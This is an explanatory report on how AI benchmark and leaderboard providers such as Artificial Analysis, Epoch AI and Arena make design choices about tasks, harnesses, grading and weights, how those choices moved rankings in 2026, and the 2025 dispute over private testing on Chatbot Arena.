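# Accountability of AI benchmark and leaderboard providers for their design choices

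## What is an AI benchmark provider, and what would it mean to hold one to account?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure what an AI model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark provider is any organisation that designs, runs or publishes benchmarks, or the rankings built from them. Providers include universities, venture-funded companies, non-profits, industry bodies, public agencies and the companies whose own models are being tested. Most of those who act on the results cannot repeat the tests. A firm choosing a model to draft its contracts, for example, has to treat the model's score as a stand-in for abilities it cannot inspect. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats AI capability as a credence good, economists' term for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge directly.

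An AI benchmark is the product of choices about which tasks to include, which answers count as right and how much credit a partly right answer earns. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies and concluded that no benchmark is neutral, and that benchmarks need as much scrutiny as the models they test. A provider's freedom to choose or change tasks, scoring, weights, sampling and publication is its methodology discretion. Holding a provider to account mostly means holding it to account for how it uses that freedom.

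### The vocabulary

SWE-bench Verified is a typical benchmark. It consists of 500 software problems from open-source projects, and a model solves a problem only if its code passes every test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recounts its history. Terminology varies. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of government AI institutes, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tests and notes that others call the same thing a benchmark.

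A leaderboard is a published ranking of models by their results on one or more benchmarks or by user votes. The company Arena, for example, shows people two anonymous answers side by side, asks which is better, and ranks models by the votes. This kind of leaderboard needs no fixed tasks because the users write the questions.

An index is a single score that combines the results of several benchmarks with chosen weights. One of the best known is the Intelligence Index, published by the ranking company Artificial Analysis. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which has nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each worth 25% of the total. The index is the weighted sum of a model's results on the nine tests, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Artificial Analysis also has to choose how to put every result on that scale. One test, AA-Briefcase,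 measures office work and produces an Elo rating, as used in chess, which rises when a model's work beats that of other models. Artificial Analysis converts the rating with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000, capped at 0 and 1, and gives the test a weight of 15%. A model with a rating of 1000 thus scores 0.25, which adds 3.75 of a possible 15 points to its index. Epoch AI, a research non-profit, gives more weight in its Epoch Capabilities Index to the benchmarks that carry the most signal about general ability, an approach it compares to an IQ test.

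The harness, or scaffold, is the software, prompts and tools through which a model runs on a benchmark. Stirrup, the harness for AA-Briefcase, gives the model an isolated computer without internet access and lets it work for up to 500 turns on each task. The score therefore depends on both the model and the harness.

A private test set consists of tasks or answers that the provider withholds from the public so that developers cannot train on them. MLCommons, an industry consortium, wrote 24,000 prompts per language for its AILuminate safety benchmark, released 12,000 for practice and kept the other 12,000 for the official test.

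A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. When MATH Level 5, a set of mathematics problems, neared saturation, Epoch AI added a harder set.

### Who the providers are

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) has been prominent among university groups. Its *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* describes an open-source testing framework with public leaderboards for fields such as medicine and finance. Bommasani, Zhang and colleagues, from the HELM team, name researchers, policymakers and the broader public as its users. Academic projects can also lose their staff. HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers keep the code and leaderboards available on a best-effort basis but add no new evaluations, so nobody is employed to answer for the rankings.

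Commercial ranking companies are at the well-funded end of the range. Arena began as Chatbot Arena, a project of researchers at UC Berkeley, became a company in 2025 and reports $250 million in venture funding. Its leaderboard is meant for everyone, and developers watch it closely. The company says users' votes have already changed how models are trained and which ones are released. Artificial Analysis aims more directly at buyers. According to its *FAQ*, its purpose is to help developers, researchers and businesses choose the AI technology that suits them. The company says it benchmarks more than 500 models and that thousands of enterprises consult its site daily when choosing what to use.

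Epoch AI writes for researchers, practitioners and policymakers, and gets most of its funding from grants and donations. Its benchmarking hub combines scores from tests its own staff ran with scores taken from other organisations' leaderboards or primary sources. For most of its own runs, readers can open a log that shows each answer and how it was marked. Epoch AI states that it relies on the original providers for the outside results.

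MLCommons intends its AILuminate results to guide development, inform purchasers, and support standards bodies and policymakers. It publishes grades in words, and all but the top grade are relative to a reference system. A chat system is graded "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many violating responses as the reference system, and "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed target, which is fewer than 0.1% violating responses. A purchaser would therefore be wrong to read "Good" as a statement about absolute safety.

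Governments have come to this later. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a testing programme in July 2026. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes the programme as a neutral host for tests on data that developers have never seen. Developers submit models voluntarily and learn how their models compare with others. NIST also publishes a leaderboard with a measure of uncertainty for each score, and says this is not a recommendation or endorsement. The programme opened with three tests and results from one model, and according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST warned against treating early results as a forecast of general performance.

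Lastly, developers publish tests of their own. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and developers across the industry, including OpenAI, came to routinely report scores on it when announcing new models. OpenAI had therefore helped shape a test used to evaluate both its own models and its competitors'. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers stop too.

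These types overlap, and several organizations often contribute to one published score. Zapier built AutomationBench, a test of office software tasks. Artificial Analysis runs a private portion of it, has sorted the checks into goals and prohibitions using its own classification, and includes the result in its index. If that component misleads someone, it is not obvious which company should answer for it. *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (Zhao, Bangash and colleagues, 2024), a study of 1,045 leaderboards, uses "leaderboard operators" for everyone from the designers to the maintainers and publishers. That broad term is convenient for research, but a complaint needs to identify a more specific party.

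### Providers and auditors

An auditor, as the term is used here, examines a particular model for a client under a contract. The contract sets what the auditor will look at, what access it gets and who may see the findings. The provider of a public ranking decides all of this alone and publishes the results, usually without any agreement with readers and sometimes without one with the developers whose models it ranks.

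Dave and colleagues class both auditors and public leaderboards as evaluation providers, which makes sense for modelling how scores move through a market. For accountability, though, the difference between them is large. An auditor can fit the test to the client's purpose. In NAAIMES's example of a hiring tool, one firm may care most about not missing strong candidates and another about filtering out weak ones, and the evaluator should measure accordingly. A public ranking has no single client, so it has to use the same weights for a hospital and a games studio. If an audit goes wrong, the client can also appeal to a contract, while a reader of a free leaderboard needs other grounds for a complaint.

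The distinction is between roles, and the same organisation may have both. Artificial Analysis sells custom benchmarking alongside its public rankings, and Epoch AI offers model evaluations to companies and governments as a paid or commissioned service (*Making sense of AI*). Conflicts of interest can arise between the two roles. NIST's programme mixes them in another way, because developers accept a participation agreement before their models go on a public leaderboard.

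### Four questions

Calls for accountability are common and tend to be broad. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), for instance, calls on the community to hold the powerful accountable for capturing and gaming evaluation in their own favour. For a court, a regulator or a customer to use such a demand, it must specify what duty the provider owes, to whom, who checks that the provider has met it, and what happens if it has not.

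Arena, under its earlier name LMArena, pledged that its leaderboard would never be biased towards or against any provider, meaning any model developer. The company imposed this duty on itself. Duties may also come from a contract, legislation or a profession's accepted practice. Accepted practice is a weak source for now. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the January 2026 announcement of a draft guide, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Without consistent practices, it is hard to say what a careful benchmark provider would have done.

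It is less clear whom the promise protects. A score that is too low harms the developer, who may lose sales, while one that is too high harms the buyer, who pays for abilities the model lacks. The users who cast the votes also have an interest, since the ranking is presented as reflecting their preferences. A rule written for one of these groups may not help the others.

Outsiders cannot confirm that a private test set's questions are sound if they may not see them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) presents a formal model in which publishing live test items degrades a benchmark, while openness about procedure, together with institutional independence, raises accountability and so validity. The result depends on how the model is set up, but the distinction is useful because a provider can disclose how it selects, scores and retires questions without disclosing the questions. Secrecy does not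 guarantee a better test. Dave and colleagues simulated a market of developers, buyers and regulators, and found that withholding test items brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so it gives only a tentative reason for someone outside the provider to review private tests.

LMArena has pointed to commercial consequences, writing that neutrality and the community's trust would always be essential to the success of its business. This is partly right, because a ranking that nobody believes is worth little. But commercial pressure works only if users can tell when a ranking has become biased, and people consult rankings because they cannot judge the models for themselves.

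### Four kinds of fault

The right response to a bad score also depends on its cause. An honest error is a mistake that the provider did not know about and would have wanted to fix. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) carries a notice dated June 3, 2026, about a bug that affected the first version of the leaderboard. SWE-bench Verified is a more instructive case because OpenAI had checked it carefully. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems before OpenAI chose 500. It later audited 138 of the 500 that one of its models had failed to solve consistently, and found material faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions because they required a detail, such as a particular function name, that the task never mentioned. The audited problems were not a random sample, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower, but even if all the other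 problems were sound, about 82 of the 500, or one in six, were defective. Providers should respond to honest errors by promptly correcting the benchmark and publishing a notice, or by withdrawing it. Heavy penalties would mostly discourage providers from auditing themselves.

A design choice can be contestable without being a mistake. In 2024 Anthropic reported that a new version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Epoch AI ran the same test 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings, and both figures may be accurate for the settings used. Artificial Analysis made another contestable choice in August 2026, when it replaced the LLM judges (language models that grade other models' answers) behind parts of its index. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the change and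 reported a slight rise in scores. In such cases a provider should disclose its choice and give its reasons, so that others can disagree in an informed way. A regulator that punished the choice itself would end up making design decisions for providers, such as how to weight an index.

Undisclosed favouritism means the provider treats some developers better than others without telling its readers. It might allow one company more attempts, or let it see the questions early. The ranking can then mislead even if every published score accurately records a real test. Outsiders will rarely detect this from the leaderboard alone, so correction notices don't help. The remedy has to include equal terms, or disclosure of unequal ones, and someone with access to the provider's records.

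Deception is knowingly publishing something false, for example a score from a test that nobody ran, or a claim of independence by a provider that sells places on its leaderboard. It warrants penalties and compensation. Developers can also be at fault. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model on LMArena that it had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that it would tighten its own policies. It attributed the problem to Meta's interpretation of the rules and did not allege deceit. Whether that was generous is hard to know from outside, because the difference between a misunderstanding and a deception depends on what people at Meta knew at the time. A provider's honest error can also become deception if its staff find a bug and it leaves the affected score up without saying anything.

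## Which choices are left to the provider, and how far can they move a ranking?

A provider chooses the tasks, the harness, the number of repeats, the grader, the weights and when to retire a test. When Artificial Analysis replaced its LLM judges in August 2026, most models' index scores moved by less than a point. Other choices can move a score by more than 30 points. Each choice may be defensible, but an equally defensible alternative might put another model first.

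### Tasks

Two tests of the same skill can rank the same models in opposite orders. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, as coding agents. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model completes jobs through a computer's command line, Astra scored 56% and Sol 37%. On DeepSWE, another coding test, Sol scored 72% and Astra 68%. A provider that used only DeepSWE would publish accurate scores and rank Sol above Astra in coding.

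Providers also choose which tasks count toward a ranking. For its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis uses a hard subset of 40 of the 70 physics research problems in CritPt, which leaves more room for scores to rise. It builds the index mainly from English text tasks and reports other languages separately, so doing badly in Hindi or Swahili does not lower a model's place in the main ranking.

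Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used tests, from 2% of MMLU Math to 42% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Such errors may not affect all models equally, because a model trained on the wrong official answer can score higher than one that solves the problem correctly.

### Harness and settings

On tests where a model acts over many steps, the harness can change the score substantially. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed the score by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The difference was larger in a 2026 case. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles in unfamiliar environments, with a harness that rival developers could not use, and 62.7% with the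 benchmark's standard harness.

Epoch AI describes a dilemma in choosing a harness. A standard harness makes models easier to compare, while commercial products such as Anthropic's Claude Code give a better idea of what a model can do at its best. But an evaluator who customises the harness for each model risks tuning it to the test. Artificial Analysis uses both approaches. Its Intelligence Index runs every model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 through one harness, and Astra scores 59%. Its separate Coding Agent Index runs Astra inside Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and Astra scores 56%. The three-point difference is small, but it would decide the order of two models that are otherwise tied.

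Most leading models also have an effort setting, which controls how long they reason before answering. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gains 23 points on the index between its lowest and highest settings, while its cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. The blogger Zvi noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index at its "max" setting, but that the leading models tied at 62 one setting lower. A provider that headlines each model's best setting may therefore be ranking configurations that many customers would find too expensive.

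A model's score can depend on which hosting company or interface the tester uses to reach it. When Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosting companies and kept everything else the same, every model's score differed between hosts. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, which the test marked wrong. MiniMax, a model developer, reported a gap of 23 percentage points on a customer-service test between its own interface and the standard one. If a benchmark provider doesn't notice such faults, it will attribute them to the model.

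### Repeats and attempts

A model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for one open model on GPQA Diamond and got averages from 74% to 80%. It could not call the differences statistically significant because the test has only 198 questions. The standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), is 3 percentage points for p = 0.77 and n = 198, so a single run can land 6 points above or below the model's true rate. Repeating the test averages out the variation between runs but does not remove the uncertainty that comes from having few questions.

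Artificial Analysis runs each test in its index between one and five times. It runs AA-Briefcase, a test of office work whose 91 tasks make up 15% of the index, once. For version 4.2, the company estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1% for the whole index, based on more than ten repeats with certain models. A commenter on Hacker News asked where the data behind this figure were. Even if the figure is right, it measures only the variation between repeated runs of the same design and leaves out the uncertainty that comes from choosing that design over another.

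The rule for scoring repeated attempts can matter more than the number of attempts. Suppose a model solves each task 80% of the time, independently on each try. It scores 80% if the provider counts only first attempts, 99.8% (1 − 0.2⁴) if one success in four attempts is enough, and 33% (0.8⁵) if it must succeed on all five attempts. Providers use all three kinds of rule. Artificial Analysis counts first attempts on most of its tests but requires five successes out of five on AA-AnalystAgent, a data-analysis test outside the index. OpenAI's 99.2% for Astra on a reverse-engineering test, which Willison reports, is the rate of success within four attempts.

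Developers that publish their own results have the same freedom. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of Astra's launch page and found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publication, including a hallucination rate that it first gave as 4.2%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, harness and run, and that its fixes gave the best estimate of the released model's performance. That may well be true, but when results vary this much, whoever chooses which run to report can improve a figure without making up data.

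### Graders and scoring rules

A scoring rule can change a model's score substantially even when a program checks the answers. On AutomationBench, Artificial Analysis gives partial credit for each goal a model achieves, but zero for the task if the model breaks a prohibition. Astra scores 68.5% under this rule, which is the figure the index uses, and 41.6% if only perfectly completed tasks count. Small technical limits can also affect scores. Until September 2026, the company stopped programs after 60 seconds on SciCode, a scientific programming test, and so marked some slow but correct code as wrong. It then raised the limit to 300 seconds.

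Providers also choose how to score refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had safety filters that blocked many questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Testers could let a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer in its place or count the refusal as a failure. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives results from Vals AI, a testing company that published scores under both rules. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when the weaker model filled in, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. Its average over all of Vals AI's tests barely moved, from 75.14% to 74.92%. Artificial Analysis included the substitute's answers, on roughly 8% of tasks, and labels its scores for the later Fable 5.1 "with fallback" to mark the same policy. Neither rule is wrong, because the lower score matters to a chemist whose questions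 are refused but not to an office that never asks about chemistry.

LLM judges give the ranked developers an indirect part in the grading. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models it also ranks. One judge from the panel decides each check or comparison. The company says a panel reduces bias toward submissions from the judge's own model family. In June 2026 it also introduced a rotating panel for GDPval-AA, another test of office work, where one Google model had previously judged every comparison (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

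A panel reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. If every judge favours its own family, the three companies with models on the panel share the benefit, while Meta and DeepSeek get none. The provider still relies on a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to decide whether answers match the official ones on HLE-Diamond, a set of expert-level questions worth 10% of the index. Matching answers is less subjective than judging a presentation, and the provider chose this model after comparing its verdicts with human ones. Changing the grader can still affect individual models' scores. The August switch moved most scores by under a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7.

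Model developers also control how long a judge model remains available. In the first half of 2026, Artificial Analysis had to replace two of its judges because Google withdrew the models.

### Weights

An index is a weighted average:

I = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, with w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

Here sᵢ is a model's score on test i, and wᵢ is that test's weight. The weights can decide which model ranks higher, as in this example with two invented models.

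| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 | Index, equal weights | Index, weights 15/35/25/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 58 |
| Model B | 50 | 66 | 62 | 60 | 59.5 | 61.1 |

Equal weights put A ahead by half a point, and the second set puts B ahead by 3.1 points, but a much smaller change in the weights is enough to reverse the order. With the last two categories fixed at 25% each, the models tie when about 1.4 percentage points of weight move from category 1 to category 2, leaving them at about 23.6% and 26.4%. Any larger shift puts B ahead. Hardly anyone could argue on principle that 25% is right for category 1 and 23.6% is wrong.

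Reweighting the tests cannot reverse the order of two models if one scores at least as high as the other on every test. This is rarely true of leading models. IT之家 pointed out that no model led on all nine tests in version 5 of the Intelligence Index.

The way a provider converts results to a common scale acts as a second, less visible weight. Artificial Analysis divides AA-Briefcase ratings by 2,000 and gives them a published weight of 15%, so an advantage of 90 rating points adds about 0.7 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would raise that to 1.35 points, as long as the rating stayed below the cap, without changing the published weight.

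### Retiring a test

When Artificial Analysis released version 4.0 of its index in January 2026, it dropped three tests, including MMLU-Pro, which covers general knowledge, and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that scores on both were saturated, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 90.1% on MMLU-Pro and 96.68% on AIME 2025, where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 96.88%. After the change, the top index score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, although no model had got worse.

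A saturated test has little influence on the order of the leaders. Even at a weight of 10%, the gap between those two AIME scores would amount to 0.02 index points. Dropping the test can change the order, however, because the provider has to give its weight to tests on which the leaders still differ. The choice of replacement therefore deserves more scrutiny than the decision to drop the test. Saturation also depends on the models being compared, since a test that no longer separates the leaders may still separate the small, cheap models that many firms use.

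### The Intelligence Index in September 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. In a summary that Willison quoted, Artificial Analysis first gave the model 61 points on its index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The index was then at version 4.1.1, an August patch to version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis had released in June.

The next day Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2. It added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, Surge AI's test of reasoning over long professional documents, and removed GPQA Diamond as saturated. It also corrected answer keys in a long-document test, raised SciCode's time limit and changed most of the weights. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, from the Turkish public broadcaster, gives the new scores as 57 for Fable 5.1 and 55 for Astra, which now led Sol by four points.

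Version 4.3 followed within days. Artificial Analysis replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder version 4.0, and replaced a banking customer-service test with AutomationBench-AA. Fable 5.1 and Astra were now tied for first place at 53, with Sol at 47. The company's page on Astra, dated September 9, opens with the tie and with Astra's lower cost, $3.26 per task against $7.63.

The table shows each version's weights in per cent, with the two models' scores at the bottom. The version 5 scores are from Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

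| Test | 4.1.1 (August) | 4.2 (September) | 4.3 (September) | 5.0 (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (office work) | 20 | 10 | 10 | – |
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | – | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 14 | 5 | – | – |
| AutomationBench-AA (office software) | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | – | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
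| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8 | 10 | 10 | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | – | – | – | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | – | – | – | 15 |
| CritPt (physics research) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 6 | – | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, later HLE-Diamond | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge and false answers) | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| AA-LCR (long-document questions) | 6 | 5 | 5 | – |
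| **GPT-6 Astra** | 61 | 55 | 53 | 57 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | 66 | 57 | 53 | 49 |

The company gave two reasons for acting immediately. First, the leading models were advancing so fast that the index risked losing its usefulness. The company said it had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable through recent major launches, had been building version 5 for months, and was now bringing parts of it forward. The second reason was gaming, which it aimed to curb by raising the combined weight of tests with private tasks or answers from about 20% in version 4.1 to 40% in 4.2 and 45% in 4.3.

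One Hacker News commenter wrote that the update gave OpenAI a boost and that its timing was unfortunate, though not necessarily improper. The commenter thought it would have looked better before the releases of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, but granted that launches come so fast that no moment is ideal. Another, blunter comment was that the company had realised equal scores for Astra and Sol looked silly and had rushed out an index that fitted people's expectations. These are outsiders' guesses about motive, but the shift they noticed is real. In about a week, Astra went from level with Sol to six points ahead of it, and from five points behind Fable 5.1 to level with it.

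Of the four tests that joined the index or changed version in September, Astra beat Fable 5.1 on GDP.pdf, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA, while Fable 5.1 led on AA-Briefcase, which got the largest weight of the four. Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%, a difference worth 0.7 index points at the test's 10% weight. The reweighting helped Astra more clearly against Sol. It halved the weight of GDPval-AA, on which Astra did worse than Sol, and added three percentage points to the weight of AA-Omniscience, on which Astra's hallucination rate was 51% and Sol's was 92%.

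### Version 5

Artificial Analysis released version 5 on October 28, 2026, and IT之家 called it the largest overhaul since version 4. The biggest additions, weighted 15% each, were Terminal-Bench-Science and FrontierCode 2.0, in which a model must change real open-source software and scores zero if it fails any essential check. Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR. IT之家 reports that tests with private tasks or answers now carry 60% of the weight. This matches the company's own weights, since the tests that made up the private 45% in version 4.3 kept their weights and FrontierCode adds 15 percentage points.

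Astra and Fable 5.1, which had tied in September, were now eight points apart, with Astra at 57 and Fable 5.1 at 49. SciCode, on which Fable 5.1 had beaten Astra, was no longer included, and Astra had the top score on the new Terminal-Bench-Science. Two newer models, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 59 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 58, took the first two places.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fell further. IT之家 reports that the best of them had come within 3 points of the leader under version 4.3. Under version 5 the gap was 12 points, even counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, though Moonshot had not yet released its weights. IT之家 took this as evidence that private tests had removed the inflation in scores caused by training on public questions. In the Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny, *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* instead objected that secret and deliberately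 ambiguous tasks suit expensive American models.

Secrecy is at best an incomplete explanation. IT之家 found the widest gaps on HLE-Diamond, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% against 68% for the leader, and on Terminal-Bench-Science, where it scored 34% against 63%. Artificial Analysis does not list either test as private, so secrecy cannot account for these two gaps. It seems more likely that the new tasks are harder in ways that favour the strongest closed models. The fall in the rankings does not show whether buyers need these tasks done.

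Scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index are not comparable. Version 5 came ten months after version 4.0 and kept none of its tests in the same form. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, explains that he therefore records a version and a date with every score in his gallery of model designs. On November 2, 2026, only 15 of the 87 models in his gallery that Artificial Analysis covers had a version 5 score, so a new version can temporarily remove older and cheaper models from the comparison. To compare models over time, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index, which puts the main language models since November 2022 on one scale.

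### Did the results drive the changes?

Artificial Analysis published nine versions of its index between January and November 2026, four of them in September. Every revision comes after some model's launch, so timing alone proves little about why a revision was made. The important question is whether the company would have made the same changes if Astra had scored 66 at launch, and nobody outside the company can observe that directly.

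At least two of the tests added in September are older than Astra's launch. Zapier's paper on AutomationBench dates from April 2026 and Surge AI's paper on GDP.pdf from July. Artificial Analysis said it had been building parts of version 5 for months, and those parts may include its own test, AA-Briefcase. The private share also rose in version 5, as the company had said in September it would. But the company had many tests to pick from, and the dates of the papers do not show when or why it picked these ones, or when it settled their weights. The weights are the bigger worry, because a small change to them can reverse the order of two models with close scores, and an outsider could not tell when the change was made.

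Revising the index in reaction to the results would not have been improper in itself, either. If users find Astra much better than Sol and an index scores them the same, the index may well be missing something, and researchers routinely improve experiments after seeing odd results. One Hacker News commenter defended the company on these grounds but also pointed out the problem that people revisit a design after a bad result and leave it alone after a good one. If a provider revises its index only when scores contradict expectations, the index will drift toward what people already believe. Buyers then lose the main benefit of an independent measurement, which is finding out when they are wrong.

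A provider could produce better evidence with little effort. It could publish the tests and weights of its next version before the next major model launch or, if it fears gaming, deposit a dated, sealed copy with a third party. It could also publish every current model's score under the old and new versions, and say which alternative weights it considered and which model would have led under each. Over several years, outsiders could check whether unscheduled revisions tend to follow surprising results. Nine versions in one year provide some evidence, but too little for a confident answer.

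The same commenter proposed that Artificial Analysis commit to a fixed schedule of updates, whatever the results look like. This would remove most of the suspicion, but a saturated test would stay in the index until the next update, and developers could time their releases around the schedule. Releasing corrections at any time, while holding new tests and weights for the scheduled date, would help. Version 4.2 fixed answer keys and a time limit in the same release that changed the tests and weights, so readers could not tell from the new totals how much of Astra's gain came from repairs and how much from redesign.

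## How did Chatbot Arena's testing rules come under challenge, and what changed?

Arena's users write the questions, but the company decides which models enter, how often each appears, when to drop one and whose scores to publish. Those decisions led to a detailed public dispute in 2025, and the company has rewritten its policy several times since.

### From votes to scores

A simple win rate would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests. It gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that the chance of i beating j is

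P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Arena's software then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose users prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, and B to C 60% of the time. The strengths are in the ratio 2.25 : 1.5 : 1, so A should beat C in 69% of votes, even if no user has compared the two.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe the remaining steps in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. The calculation counts each win twice and each tie as one win plus one loss. Arena then takes the logarithm of each model's strength, multiplies it by 400 and adds a constant. As in chess, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and 10 points about 51%. According to Arena's FAQ, only votes cast before the models' names appear count toward the ranking.

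### Llama 4 Maverick

The Llama 4 model that Meta had customised for voters entered the leaderboard in April 2025 as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". It took second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many users assumed Meta had released this model, but the released version did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen.

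LMArena, as the company was then called, published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers. LMArena also added the publicly downloadable version to its leaderboard, where it ranked below months-old rivals, as Neowin reported. A Meta executive denied that Meta had manipulated benchmark scores.

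Meta had labelled the model experimental, and heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. But LMSYS, the research group that ran the arena with a UC Berkeley laboratory before the arena became a company, had published a policy in 2024 that limited the leaderboard to models with open weights, a public API or a public service. If nobody outside the arena could use the customised version, it did not qualify, and the organisers should have caught this before listing it.

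### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) made a much broader criticism. It examined 2 million "battles" (Arena's word for a pair of answers and the vote on them), covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the data were public. The researchers added battles from LMArena's and Cohere's records, about 197,000 prompts Cohere received through its own interface, and 5,800 battles the researchers scraped from the site.

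The researchers found the private tests in the scraped battles. Developers could enter unreleased models under code names, see the scores and decide which model to publish. The researchers asked the anonymous models who had made them, and attributed a model to a developer when it consistently named that developer. By this count, Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Meta also tested 16 on the image-understanding leaderboard, for a total of 43. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

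Models can be wrong about who made them, so these counts are estimates. But LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* did not dispute the figure of 27. The company also reported more than 300 private pre-release tests, alongside some 400 public models, in *Celebrating Community Impact*.

A developer also collects data each time its model appears in a battle, because the user's prompt usually passes through the developer's own interface. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles in a day, while the highest daily figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. Developers whose open models ran on another company's servers saw none of the prompts directly and could request only 20% of the data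 involving their models.

To test whether such data helps, the team trained three versions of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of arena data in the training mix (0%, 30% or 70%). An LLM judge compared their answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no arena data to 42.7% and then 49.9%, an overall relative gain of 112%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the version without arena data scored highest, at 66.5% against 64.4% and 65.9%. Arena data therefore improved the model's answers to the kind of prompts Arena users write, but not its general knowledge. The experiment is not evidence that Google or OpenAI trained their models this way, though they had a motive, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

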